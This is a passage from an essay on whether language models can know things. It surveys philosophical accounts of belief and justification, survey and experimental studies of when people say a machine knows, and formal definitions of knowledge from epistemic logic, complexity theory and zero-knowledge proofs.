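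The third account treats belief as a commitment. Broersen (2025) argues in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that believing involves a mental act of committing oneself to the truth of a proposition while uncertain about it, and he finds neither the act nor the uncertainty in a language model. A person who asserts that 221 is prime also takes on a public commitment, and must defend the claim or withdraw it when someone produces the factors. A chatbot can print a withdrawal and an apology, but Broersen thinks that it does so because its developers trained it to apologise when users complain, and that it often repeats the mistake.

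He may be right about the apologies, but the definition looks too strict. Most people believe the floor will hold them without ever having felt uncertain about it or performed a mental act of committing themselves to it. Krzanowski and Lipińska, who describe belief as "thinking with assent", allow that some animals have beliefs, and animals cannot defend or retract an assertion. So being able to answer for a claim seems necessary for some things believers do, such as promising and testifying, but not for believing.

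### The argument from random sampling

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues from the way language models generate text that they do not form beliefs. Because the model draws each token at random, the paper describes an answer as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens. True and false sentences come from the same distribution, and the draw does not favour the true ones. On this account, false statements are an expected result of the mechanism, and an answer is true when the probabilities happen to match the facts. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but it still estimates only which text is likely.

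This describes the draw accurately but leaves out how the model arrived at the probabilities. Suppose someone alters the division program so that, after finding the factor 13, it prints "not prime" with 95% probability and "prime" with 5% probability. Its true and false answers are now random draws from a single distribution, but the program obtained that distribution by dividing. A language model's probabilities might also depend on an internal representation of the facts, and only examining the network can show whether they do.

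The same paper lists seven differences between human judgment and the workings of a language model: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and value. How much each difference matters depends on the proposition. A model that reads a transcript can't hear the tone in which someone said "say that again and see what happens", so it may miss the threat. But tone is irrelevant to knowing that 221 is composite. Metacognition is the most relevant difference for arithmetic, because someone who knows a result can usually tell whether they worked it out or guessed.

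### Knowledge that does not guide behaviour

Broersen accepts that chatbots have knowledge, since they often answer correctly, but he argues that this knowledge does not guide what they do. In classical AI, by contrast, a knowledge-based system uses a store of facts to choose its actions, so different facts would most likely have led to different behaviour. Broersen describes chatbots that recite the rules of chess perfectly, including obscure ones, and then make an illegal move. They learned to recite the rules from texts about them and to play from records of games, and he sees no mechanism through which the rules could govern the moves. In a small experiment of his own, a chatbot agreed that it should comply with special requests but still responded when he then asked it to stop responding.

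Better models might make no illegal moves, but Broersen expects further training to hide the disconnect between what a model says about chess and how it plays without removing it. He imagines a model trained on chess books that state the rules wrongly but discuss games played by the correct rules. The model would recite the wrong rules, play legal chess and detect no conflict. In ordinary books the rules and the games agree because their human authors knew how to play. The authors are therefore a common cause of what the model says and how it plays, so the two can match without either influencing the other.

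The imagined training shows that a model's statements can conflict with its behaviour. It doesn't show that the two are separate in a model trained on consistent books, which might use a single internal representation of how a bishop moves both to state the rule and to follow it. Training can produce this sort of conflict in people too. Many English speakers learned at school that a sentence must not end with a preposition, and they routinely break the rule, but nobody concludes from this that what people know never guides what they say.

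Altering what a model reports about bishops and seeing whether it then moves them differently would be a better test than more games of chess. More games won't decide the matter, because legal play fits both hypotheses. Broersen also concedes in a footnote that instructions in a prompt do provide a mechanism by which stated knowledge guides behaviour. This may weaken his general claim, because a model that writes the rules of chess into its reasoning trace before choosing a move has put them in the same position as a prompt, where they could guide the move.

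He considers the objection that people also fail to act on what they know. He answers that a person shown such a contradiction will give reasons or excuses, then change either the behaviour or the belief. He doubts that current techniques can give a chatbot this capacity, and he admits that this won't persuade a behaviourist, who cares only about the resulting behaviour.

### Having reasons and being reliable

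On one account of justification, a program's answer is justified only if the program has reasons for it. Language models can print reasons, but Krzanowski and Lipińska argue that a reasoning trace outlines how an answer was formed, not why it is correct. In arithmetic, the reverse is closer to the truth. If a model prints "221 = 13 × 17", the product shows that the answer is correct, but it remains uncertain whether the model reached the answer that way.

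That uncertainty matters because epistemologists distinguish having a good reason for a belief from holding the belief for that reason. A juror may hear conclusive evidence of guilt but believe the defendant is guilty because he dislikes the defendant's face. Most epistemologists would say his belief isn't justified, because it doesn't rest on the evidence. A model that settled on "composite" without relying on the factors it then printed would resemble the juror.

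Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants that language models come close to meeting the reliability standard but holds that only justification by reasons produces knowledge. A knower must understand the basis on which a proposition counts as true or, failing that, must consistently evaluate how reliable the source is. Without the second option, hardly anyone could gain knowledge from an encyclopedia. Hila argues that models do neither and instead reliably transmit information that people have already established by reasoning. That description fits a model's answer about the capital of Burkina Faso better than its answer to a multiplication of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

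The main alternative comes from Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the standard statement of process reliabilism. Goldman began with ways of forming beliefs that plainly don't justify them, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation. He compared them with perception, memory and good reasoning, and concluded that the difference was reliability: the first group often leads to error and the second usually leads to truth. His theory has roughly three parts:

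1. If a belief results from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, such as seeing, it is justified.
2. Reasoning does start from other beliefs, and sound reasoning from false premises can produce falsehoods. Goldman therefore asks only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually yields truths when it starts from truths. Its results are justified if the beliefs it started from were justified.
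3. A belief loses its justification if the believer had another reliable process available, such as weighing contrary evidence, that would have led them to drop it.

This is a process view, because the belief's causal history determines whether it is justified. Two people can hold the same true belief and give the same answers about it, but one of them may be unjustified because they arrived at it by wishful thinking. The theory doesn't require a reasoning trace, though. Goldman explicitly left open whether a person with a justified belief can state a justification for it, or even knows that it is justified. He also doesn't require the richness of processing that Block looked for, so even reading a row in a table can justify a belief, provided that this process usually leads to true beliefs.

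The theory faces the generality problem when it is applied to a language model. The process that produced "221 is composite" can be described as answering questions, as answering arithmetic questions, or as answering questions about three-digit numbers by drawing nine outputs and taking a vote. Each of these has its own success rate, and a single network may be very reliable about capital cities but poor at something else. Describing the process as narrowly as possible doesn't help, because a process that only ever gives this one answer to this one question is trivially reliable if the answer is true. Human memory raises the same problem, but people have a rough shared sense of what a person's memory is good for, and nobody has used any one language model long enough to develop a similar sense of it.

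### The clairvoyant and the man with the implant

In 1980 Laurence BonJour published a counterexample to theories like Goldman's. In it, Norman is a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain subjects under normal conditions. He has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other evidence about where the President is. BonJour judges that Norman's belief is not justified because, from Norman's own point of view, it is no better than a hunch, and accepting it is irrational.

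Goldman's third condition covers a clairvoyant who ignores evidence against his powers, but Norman has no such evidence. In 1986 Goldman replied that Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed some sign of it. This reply may preserve the verdict against Norman, but it requires him to reflect on his own reliability, which simple reliabilism had seemed to make unnecessary.

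If BonJour is right, a program that reliably identifies prime numbers, but has no access to any grounds for its answers, isn't justified in them. But Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, is at fault because he could have held back. A program that cannot assess its own outputs has no such choice, so it seems wrong to call it irrational. It may not be the kind of thing that can be justified or unjustified. A reasons theorist also doesn't need to ask for much. If Norman wrote down his hunches and checked them against the newspapers for a year, he would have a good reason to trust them without any idea of how clairvoyance works. A model with access to its own record on similar questions might have the same kind of reason to trust its answers, even if it could not explain any of them.

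In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer imagines that a surgeon implants a device in the head of a Mr Truetemp without his knowledge. The device contains an accurate thermometer and produces thoughts about the temperature, which Truetemp accepts without wondering where they come from. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't *know* the temperature, because he has no idea that his thought is correct or why.

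Norman's power is a natural accident, but the surgeon designed Truetemp's device to give true results, much as developers adjust a model until its outputs match the right answers. Lehrer's verdict therefore implies that being designed for accuracy isn't enough for knowledge. Producing an explanation wouldn't help Truetemp either. If he said that he could tell the temperature from the softness of the tar on the road, when the device had produced the thought, his reason would be plausible but would have played no part in his belief. A model with an unfaithful reasoning trace would be in the same position.

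A reliabilist can reply that Truetemp does know the temperature, because people could tell hot from cold long before anyone had heard of nerve endings. Another reply is that the device isn't part of Truetemp's own cognitive equipment, so its reliability doesn't count as his. This second reply doesn't exclude language models. The network that training produces is all the equipment a model has, and nobody inserted it into an existing thinker.

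### More than one kind of knowledge

Some philosophers respond to such cases by dividing knowledge into kinds. Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires a true belief that comes from a competence, from reflective knowledge, which also requires some view of how reliable that competence is. On this account, Norman and Truetemp might have animal knowledge but lack reflective knowledge.

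Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul make a similar division for machines. According to Freire and colleagues, Yildirim and Paul propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that enable useful predictions, but lack the grounded conceptual understanding that people have. The proposal is attractive to anyone who thinks that a simple animal knows, in some thin sense, where food is. Someone with that view already accepts that a knower need not be able to give reasons, and so needs a further argument to exclude machines altogether.

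Mariel Goddu and colleagues answered that language models don't know anything. According to Freire and colleagues, Goddu's group considers it misguided and dangerous to attribute even part of human knowledge to these systems, because doing so misleads people about the technology's limits. That danger is real and is a reason to use the word "know" carefully, but it doesn't show that the weaker sense is empty. A separate term such as "instrumental knowledge" could even reduce the danger if it made clear which abilities it leaves out, though most people who hear "the chatbot knows" won't know the definition.

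### Facts about models and uses of the word "know"

Broersen, like Krzanowski and Lipińska, describes models as learning patterns in text and denies that they believe what they print or have reasons for it. Yet Broersen says that models have knowledge, while Krzanowski and Lipińska call it a category mistake to attribute human-like knowledge to them. They differ mostly in how they use the word "knowledge". Broersen uses it in the sense that a chess manual contains knowledge, and he cites Karl Popper's idea of knowledge without a knowing subject. Since nobody thinks that a manual knows how a bishop moves, he grants chatbots much less than his phrasing suggests.

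Krzanowski and Lipińska propose a separate term, "knowledgeS", for what language models have. They apply it in one place to a model's outputs and in another to the correlations inside the model. Theorists would want to distinguish the two, whether they judge knowledge by the answers alone or by the process that produces them.

Other disagreements are about the models themselves. Experiments can test whether a model's internal states differ between true and false outputs, and whether its statements about a subject and its actions have a common cause inside the network. They can also measure how reliable the model is on a stated kind of question under stated settings. If models had internal states that track the facts and guide their behaviour, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* would lose much of its argument about sampling, and Broersen would have to withdraw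 the claim that reported knowledge never guides behaviour. Krzanowski and Lipińska could keep their conclusion, because they take the traditional kind of knowledge to presuppose a mind and consciousness and set reliabilism aside, although they note that reliabilism could allow for knowledge in animals and machines.

No experiment could settle a third group of disagreements, but they are not merely verbal. People who accept every detail of Norman's case still disagree about whether he ought to trust his hunch, which is a question about what he should do. Hila's dispute with a reliabilist is of this kind. Hila worries that people who accept reliable answers without seeking reasons will understand less over time and be less able to do their duty as professionals and citizens. A reliabilist could share this worry and still say that those people, and perhaps the model too, know the answers.

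## Surveys of when people say that a machine knows

Some disagreements about machine knowledge are about what people mean by "know". To study this, researchers have asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate definitions, and lay people to judge short stories about robots, companies and humans.

### Five definitions and two professions

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, recruited volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and contacts at other universities. Of the 105 people who answered, about 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. They read an invented story in which forensic and DNA analysis establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated five statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), each of which put one definition of knowledge into informal words:

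- **True belief.** Someone knows whatever they truly believe, provided that the belief fits with their other beliefs. A lucky guess doesn't count, because a guess is not a belief.
- **Justified true belief.** This is the traditional definition, which also asks for reasons.
- **Knowledge as basic.** Nobody can break knowledge down into belief plus something else. Believing is instead an attempt at knowing.
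- **Intellectual virtue.** The believer must reach the truth because they aimed at it in the way a good thinker would. Suppose a conscientious judge convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence, and someone secretly swaps him for the real killer before the sentence. The right man goes to prison, but not because of the judge's virtue.
- **Useful prediction.** Knowledge is belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters.

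The table counts a rating of 4 or 5 as agreement and a rating of 1 or 2 as disagreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

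Even in random samples this small, chance alone could move a percentage by about 13 points for the philosophers and 16 for the computer scientists, and these volunteers were not a random sample. The gap between 62% and 57% on virtue could therefore be due to chance. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" put people off the prediction definition, because it may have suggested that all knowledge must serve some practical goal. The 84% probably also overstates philosophers' opposition to the view that knowledge is basic. That view is influential in epistemology, and it is hard to convey in one line of a five-minute survey.

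### Whether language models know, now or ever

Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. But non-human entities include animals, so these answers reveal little about machines. Two further questions in the survey were whether language models have knowledge "empirically, in practice, now" and whether they can have it in theory.

On the first question, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Both groups were more likely to say yes when asked what is possible in theory. Among the philosophers, 24% said that language models can have knowledge, 33% said that they cannot, and 43% said neither. Among the computer scientists, 55% said that they can and 21% that they cannot. The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question unclear or thought that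 there was no fact of the matter. Fierro and colleagues conclude that language models have the potential to "know" in some sense, but a majority gave that answer only among the computer scientists.

The paper appeared in November 2024, so "now" meant systems such as GPT-4, which developers have since replaced with far more capable ones. Someone who said no because the earlier models made too many mistakes might answer differently today, though someone who thinks that no program can have beliefs presumably would not.

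Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two professions disagree about whether models know things because they prefer slightly different definitions. This is plausible, since the computer scientists were more favorable to the true-belief definition, which a model can satisfy without having reasons. But comparing two groups can't show whether the individuals who accepted this definition were also the ones who credited models with knowledge. Computer scientists may instead be used to a looser sense of "know". Researchers in their field have often counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is ...", even though it might complete a paraphrase of that sentence with "Hamburg".

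### Three definitions and a platypus

Fierro and colleagues also applied three of the definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to show what they would require in practice. They checked whether the model knew that platypuses are mammals, and had it choose the most probable token at every step.

The model failed the test for the *true-belief* definition. Fierro and colleagues required the model to be confident of the statement and of everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that contradicts it. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals.

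The model met the *justified-true-belief* definition of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and added that a few mammals, the monotremes, lay eggs. They counted these steps as a justification because the steps were correct.

On the *prediction* definition, it passed again, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of most mammals and rarely leads anyone astray.

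The failure is less serious than it looks. "Mammals do not lay eggs" may be a rough generalisation, like "birds fly", which a zoologist could say while knowing that penguins cannot. The requirement is also too strict for people, since it implies that anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem that follows from them.

The passing result on justification is doubtful for a different reason. When the researchers asked the plain question, the model printed "Yes" before any explanation, so the explanation it wrote on request can't have produced that answer. Having good reasons for a belief doesn't show that the belief rests on them, as in the case of the juror who disliked the defendant's face.

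### A man, a company and a robot

Lay people have said less about definitions than about particular cases. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) analysed answers from 513 people in the United States, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". The story then included either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this". It ended with either a dry season and serious illness or heavy rain and no harm.

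Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater. For the man, the company and the robot alike, the average rating was above the midpoint when the story had stated that Jarvis knew, and below it when the story had stated that he didn't. The kind of agent made no significant difference overall. But people who have just read that a robot knows something will probably agree that it knew, and Stuart and Kneer treat this result mainly as a check that participants had taken in the story.

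They then tested whether people meant it literally. On the next screen, participants rated four descriptions: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. In a preprint reporting the same experiment, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would be more likely to say that the robot didn't "really" know than to say this of the man or the company. But the choice of words made only a small difference, which was not significantly larger for the robot than for the other two.

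Stuart and Kneer infer that people attribute real knowledge to robots and are unwilling to treat this knowledge as metaphorical. The evidence is rather weak. Participants could agree with all four descriptions and didn't have to choose between them. The quotation marks also made little difference for the human employee, although it would be odd to say that a man who knew about the pollution only "knew" about it. Many participants may have ignored the marks.

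Participants treated the robot and the man similarly, with one exception. When Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the man, a difference that did not appear when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm people want to hold a human responsible, and so play down what the machine knew. The exception comes from one comparison among many, and the overall test for such a pattern was not significant, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is replicated, people's use of "know" depends partly on whom they want to blame.

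### The same warning in three different robots

In a separate experiment with 347 people, described in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart varied the robot's capacities. Jarvis was always a robot and was always aware of a 20% probability that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. The simplest robot had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. A second robot also had the two missing concepts, could converse, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking. A third also had something like emotions, having learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor.

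Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk. Ratings for the second and third robots did not differ significantly. The robot's capacities were described in a few sentences but had a large effect on the ratings, accounting for about 35% of the variation after allowing for the other factors in the experiment (partial eta squared = 0.347).

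Kneer and Stuart identify the robot's grasp of other minds as the threshold. Their design can't isolate that factor, because the second robot also gained new concepts and the ability to converse. A simpler explanation is that a robot with no concept of human health can't believe that anyone's health is at risk, however well it estimates the probability of pollution.

The result is consistent with both the process view and the answers-only view. People considered what was inside the robot as well as what it did, which fits the process view. But the three robots also differed in the answers they would give, since a robot without the concept of health would fail questions about health.

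### Confidence, truth and reasons

Another experiment varied truth, belief and justification separately, though it did not involve machines. For *Justified True Belief revisited*, a 2026 preprint, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues surveyed 1,295 people in the United States, with quotas to match the national population. Each person read 16 short descriptions of a man called Steve and judged whether he knew a particular proposition. The two propositions were that an astrophysical phenomenon called Galactic Pulse exists and that increased nitrous oxide emissions accelerate climate change.

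The descriptions varied four things independently. Steve was either confident or uncertain. The proposition was either true or false, and the description said which. His support for it was strong or weak and came from science, members of his own political party or members of the opposing party. He was either open to new ideas or content with his existing beliefs. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate each one's average effect on people's judgments across all combinations of the others, which statisticians call the average marginal component effect.

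Making Steve uncertain instead of confident lowered by about 42 percentage points (an effect of about −0.42) the share of participants who said that he knew the proposition. Making the proposition true instead of false raised that share by about 18 points, and varying the kind of justification changed it by between 0 and 5 points. More than half of the participants said that Steve knew a false proposition when he was confident of it, while only about a quarter said that he knew a true one when he had strong justification but was uncertain.

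Fischer and colleagues conclude that people prioritise conviction over truth and justification. Some of the pattern is less surprising than this conclusion suggests. The traditional definition of knowledge also requires belief, so a philosopher too might deny that an uncertain Steve knows. People also use "know" for a strong conviction that turned out wrong, as in "I just knew it would rain, and it didn't". And a reader may assume that a confident man has good reasons that the story leaves out. It is harder to explain why justification had almost no effect, though part of the reason may be that hearing about Galactic Pulse from one's political friends is poor evidence even when nearly all of them agree.

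Because Steve is a human being, the experiment doesn't show that people would credit a chatbot with more knowledge if it wrote in a confident tone. A person's confidence is usually evidence of what they believe, but users may learn that a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything and stop treating its tone as evidence. Researchers could test whether a chatbot's tone matters by showing people a confident and a hesitant version of the same chatbot answer and asking whether the chatbot knows.

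### How attributions to chatbots shift

People's views of real language models can change without any change in the models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos, each under five minutes long, presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

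Those who had watched the companion video attributed these capacities to a greater degree than the other groups did. Chen and colleagues found the same in a second study with 604 people nine months later. In that study, those who had watched the machine video were also less likely to rely on a model's logically inconsistent answers when looking up facts. The main result concerns mental capacities in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the word "know". Still, if a five-minute video can change how much of a mind people see in a model, their opinions can't depend only on the model's actual capacities.

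People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Stuart and Kneer cite work by Jaime Banks in which people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike. But when she asked them directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no.

Usage is evidence in a dispute about the meaning of an ordinary word. If nearly all competent speakers said that a reliable calculator knows things, a philosopher who insisted that "know" excludes calculators would probably be talking about a different concept. But speakers can share a concept and still misapply it because they are wrong about the facts, as people did when they called whales fish. Stuart and Kneer similarly note in their preprint that people's willingness to attribute mental states to machines doesn't make those attributions correct. Their participants could at least rely on the story for what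 Jarvis knew. Someone who says that a chatbot knows a fact has no such story to rely on, and may be assuming things about its workings that only an examination of the system could confirm.

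## Mathematical definitions of what a program knows

Logicians, computer scientists and cryptographers have defined knowledge in ways that can be applied to a program without relying on anyone's opinion of it. They needed these definitions for practical work, such as determining when the information on one computer on a network guarantees that another has received a message, or whether the person logging in to an account has its key. The definitions leave out most of what philosophers discuss under belief and meaning, but anyone can calculate what they imply for a particular program, and some of the implications are strange.

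### Knowledge as information

Epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge, defines knowledge in terms of the situations a system might be in. Halpern and Pucella give the standard definition in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, where an agent knows a fact if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible. A machine doesn't consider anything possible in the ordinary sense, so computer scientists use its internal state instead. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994) use "local state" to mean all the information a component has access to. The component knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation where the component would have the local state it has now.

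McCarthy's thermostat is a simple case. Suppose that in every possible situation where its switch is closed, the room is below 19 degrees. Then, when the switch is closed, the thermostat knows that the room is below 19 degrees. It doesn't know whether the room is at 12 or 18 degrees, since the switch would be closed either way. If the possible situations include one where the switch has jammed shut in a warm room, the thermostat no longer knows that the room is below 19 degrees when the switch is closed.

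Halpern and colleagues describe a network in which computer A keeps sending a message to computer B until A knows that B has it. A would know this after receiving an acknowledgement from B, or a message that a third computer could have sent only if B had already received A's. Under the definition, A knows as soon as the third computer's message arrives, even if A's program never draws the inference and keeps sending.

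This definition makes every agent *logically omniscient*, meaning that it knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. In symbols, with K for "the agent knows that",

(Kp and K(if p then q)) implies Kq.

Under this definition, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its state. An agent that knows p and "if p then q" therefore also knows q, and every agent knows whatever is true in every possible situation. The thermostat thus knows that 221 is composite, and it knows the factors of every 600-digit number. Likewise, an eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message knows what it contains if only one message could have produced that ciphertext.

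Halpern and colleagues explain that a designer ascribes this knowledge to the parts of a system, which need not compute it or be able to use it to answer questions. The definition therefore doesn't support the answers-only view, because a system can know something it is unable to print. It doesn't support the process view either, because what a system knows depends only on which situations its state can distinguish, not on how it calculates. The definition is useful for asking whether information has reached some part of a network, but not for telling the three prime-testing programs apart, since by this definition all three knew that 221 was composite before they ran.

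Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to avoid logical omniscience. The first lists the sentences that the agent knows. The second adds the requirement that the agent be aware of a sentence in order to know it. The third lets the agent consider impossible worlds, such as one where 221 is prime, and the fourth has the agent compute what it knows with an algorithm. In their most permissive forms, all four can represent an agent that knows any finite collection of sentences and nothing else, even if the collection is incoherent. By themselves, then, they don't determine what an agent ought to count as knowing, though the algorithm at least explains where the list of known sentences comes from.

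### Knowledge as answers

A knowledge base is a store of facts with procedures for reasoning about them. *The Logic of Knowledge Bases* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2022) explains that people tell such a system what it needs to know and expect it to infer the rest. *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation* (Levesque, 1984) characterises knowledge bases by what people can ask them or tell them, rather than by the sentences they store.

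Suppose someone tells a knowledge base that either Ann or Bob has the key. It should answer "yes" if asked whether somebody has the key and "no" if asked whether it knows who. Levesque's language allows questions of the second kind, which are about the base's own knowledge. If someone then adds that Bob doesn't have the key, the base should answer "yes" when asked whether Ann has it. It doesn't matter whether the base stores "Ann has the key" or works it out when asked.

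This is close to an answers-only definition, but the right answers are those that follow from the facts in the base, and a real program may not be able to find them. Even for simple formulas using "and", "or" and "not", no known method can always check quickly whether one follows from another. According to Halpern and colleagues, Levesque proposed a stricter test of what follows, which a computer can run quickly on formulas in a certain standard form. A program that answers "Yes" when the test succeeds and "?" otherwise will make no mistakes on such formulas, but it will miss some consequences.

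Halpern and colleagues define knowledge by the answers that a system's own algorithm gives. In their model, the system's local state consists of data and an algorithm. Given a statement p and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the system has *algorithmic knowledge* of p if the answer is "Yes". "No" means that the system doesn't know p, not that p is false. "?" means that the algorithm couldn't determine whether the system knows p.

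Halpern and colleagues specify which algorithm a system uses in each state, because they argue that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. A simpler definition would say that a system knows the answer to a question if it can run some algorithm that gives the right answer. Under that definition, every computer would know the answer to every yes/no question, because any computer can run a program that always prints "Yes" and another that always prints "No", and one of them is right for any single question.

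A program that prints "Yes" to everything has algorithmic knowledge of every statement, including false ones, so the definition so far can be read as one of belief. Adding *soundness* turns it into a definition of knowledge. A sound algorithm answers "Yes" to a statement p only if the system knows p in the sense of epistemic logic, and "No" only if it doesn't know p. An algorithm is *complete* if it never answers "?".

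With slight changes, the three prime-testing programs fit this scheme:

- The lookup program is sound if its table has no errors and it prints "?" for numbers above 1,000. It is not complete.
- The division program is sound and complete, given enough time.
- The Fermat program is unsound, because it calls 341 prime. It becomes sound if someone changes it to print "?" wherever it now prints "prime". It would then know that a great many numbers are composite but would not know of any number that it is prime.

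The only condition on the process is that the algorithm must be the system's own, so a correct table and a correct calculation count equally. This favours the answers-only view. Soundness resembles the reliabilist's condition on knowledge but is much stricter, since it allows no error in any situation.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that the algorithm represents what a system knows how to do, while its data represent the facts it knows. An expert and a novice at blackjack may see the same cards, but the expert has a better procedure for deciding whether to draw another. The researchers admit that the distinction is not always clear, since an engineer can treat a decryption key as data or as part of the decryption procedure. The lookup program's table is equally hard to classify as data or as part of the algorithm.

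### What it takes to know a very large prime

The scheme so far doesn't account for how long the algorithm takes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) thinks running time matters to what "know" means. He starts with the phrase "the largest known prime". In 2011 that prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. Mathematicians would call it known even if nobody had printed out its digits. It seems enough that the expression specifies exactly one number and that somebody has proved that number prime.

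But then anyone could break the record at once with "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1". That expression also picks out exactly one number, which is prime by definition. A program could find it by testing larger numbers in turn, and the search would end because there is always a prime between N and 2N. Yet hardly anyone would say that this prime is known.

Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for printing the digits of 2^k − 1 but no provably fast method for printing those of the next prime. He calls a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits, such as the square or cube. For 2^k − 1, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of digits.

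Number theorists conjecture that the gap between neighbouring primes with n digits is never more than about n^2. Aaronson notes that, oddly, a proof of this would make the next prime count as known, because a search would need to test only about n^2 candidates. For a prime of 13 million digits, however, that is about 1.7 × 10^14 candidates, each of which would take a long time to test. A search that is "fast" in Aaronson's sense can therefore still be far too slow to find the prime's digits in practice.

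A smaller example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker shows the difficulty with omniscience. Many people can work out whether 43 × 37 = 1,591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1,600 − 9. Most would find it much harder to give the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers express the same fact, so it is hard to say whether these people know it.

Aaronson suggests looking at whole families of questions. A person can know how to multiply quickly without knowing how to factor quickly. Aaronson adds that people can be credited with every consequence of this kind of know-how without becoming omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some basic operations, including addition and multiplication, and rules for building new procedures from old ones. The procedures that can be built this way are exactly the ones that are fast in Aaronson's sense, meaning that they run in polynomial time. Someone who had mastered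 all of them still could not factor large numbers quickly unless a fast method of factoring exists.

A single question belongs to many families, and how hard it is depends on which family it is treated as part of. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard for a person who treats it as a question about a large number, and easy for one who notices that the number ends in 0. Reliabilists face the same generality problem when they have to say which process produced a belief. Aaronson answers that the agent must have a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it. A judge can test this by asking about other large numbers, so the proposal stays close to the answers-only view. It adds a limit on resources, much as Dennett did to exclude Block's table of conversations.

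### Proving that one knows a secret

Cryptographers need a definition of knowledge for cases where the knower keeps the answer secret. For example, the owner of an account has a private key, x, and publishes a number, y, calculated from it. To log in, she must convince the other side that she knows x without revealing it. Lindell points out in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge* that proving an x corresponding to y exists wouldn't show that she knows it, because one exists for every possible y.

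In his slides, Lindell first says that a machine knows something if it can output it, then asks what "can" means. Cryptographers describe a second program, the *knowledge extractor*, which queries the machine and tries to compute the secret from its replies. The extractor has to use those replies because a program that outputs the secret without them might have no connection with the machine. The same extractor must work for every secret and for every machine that can convince a verifier it knows the secret, so nobody can have built the secret into the extractor. It must also be fast, or it could find the secret by trying every possibility.

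A protocol that Claus Schnorr devised in the late 1980s shows how this works. The program that claims to know the secret is the prover, and the program it has to convince is the verifier. In a small example, every product is replaced by its remainder on division by 23. Since 2^11 = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1, the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so only an exponent's remainder on division by 11 matters. The secret is x = 7. The public number is y = 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23.

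1. The prover picks a random number r from 0 to 10, say 3, and sends the commitment t = 2^3 = 8.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c from 0 to 10, say 4, and sends it.
3. The prover replies with s = r + c × x = 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which leaves 9 on division by 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2^s equals t × y^c. Here 2^9 = 512 leaves 6. On the other side 13^4 leaves 18, and 8 × 18 = 144 also leaves 6, so the verifier accepts.

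The check succeeds because 2^(r + cx) equals 2^r × (2^x)^c. The reply doesn't reveal x, because the prover added a random r that the verifier never sees.

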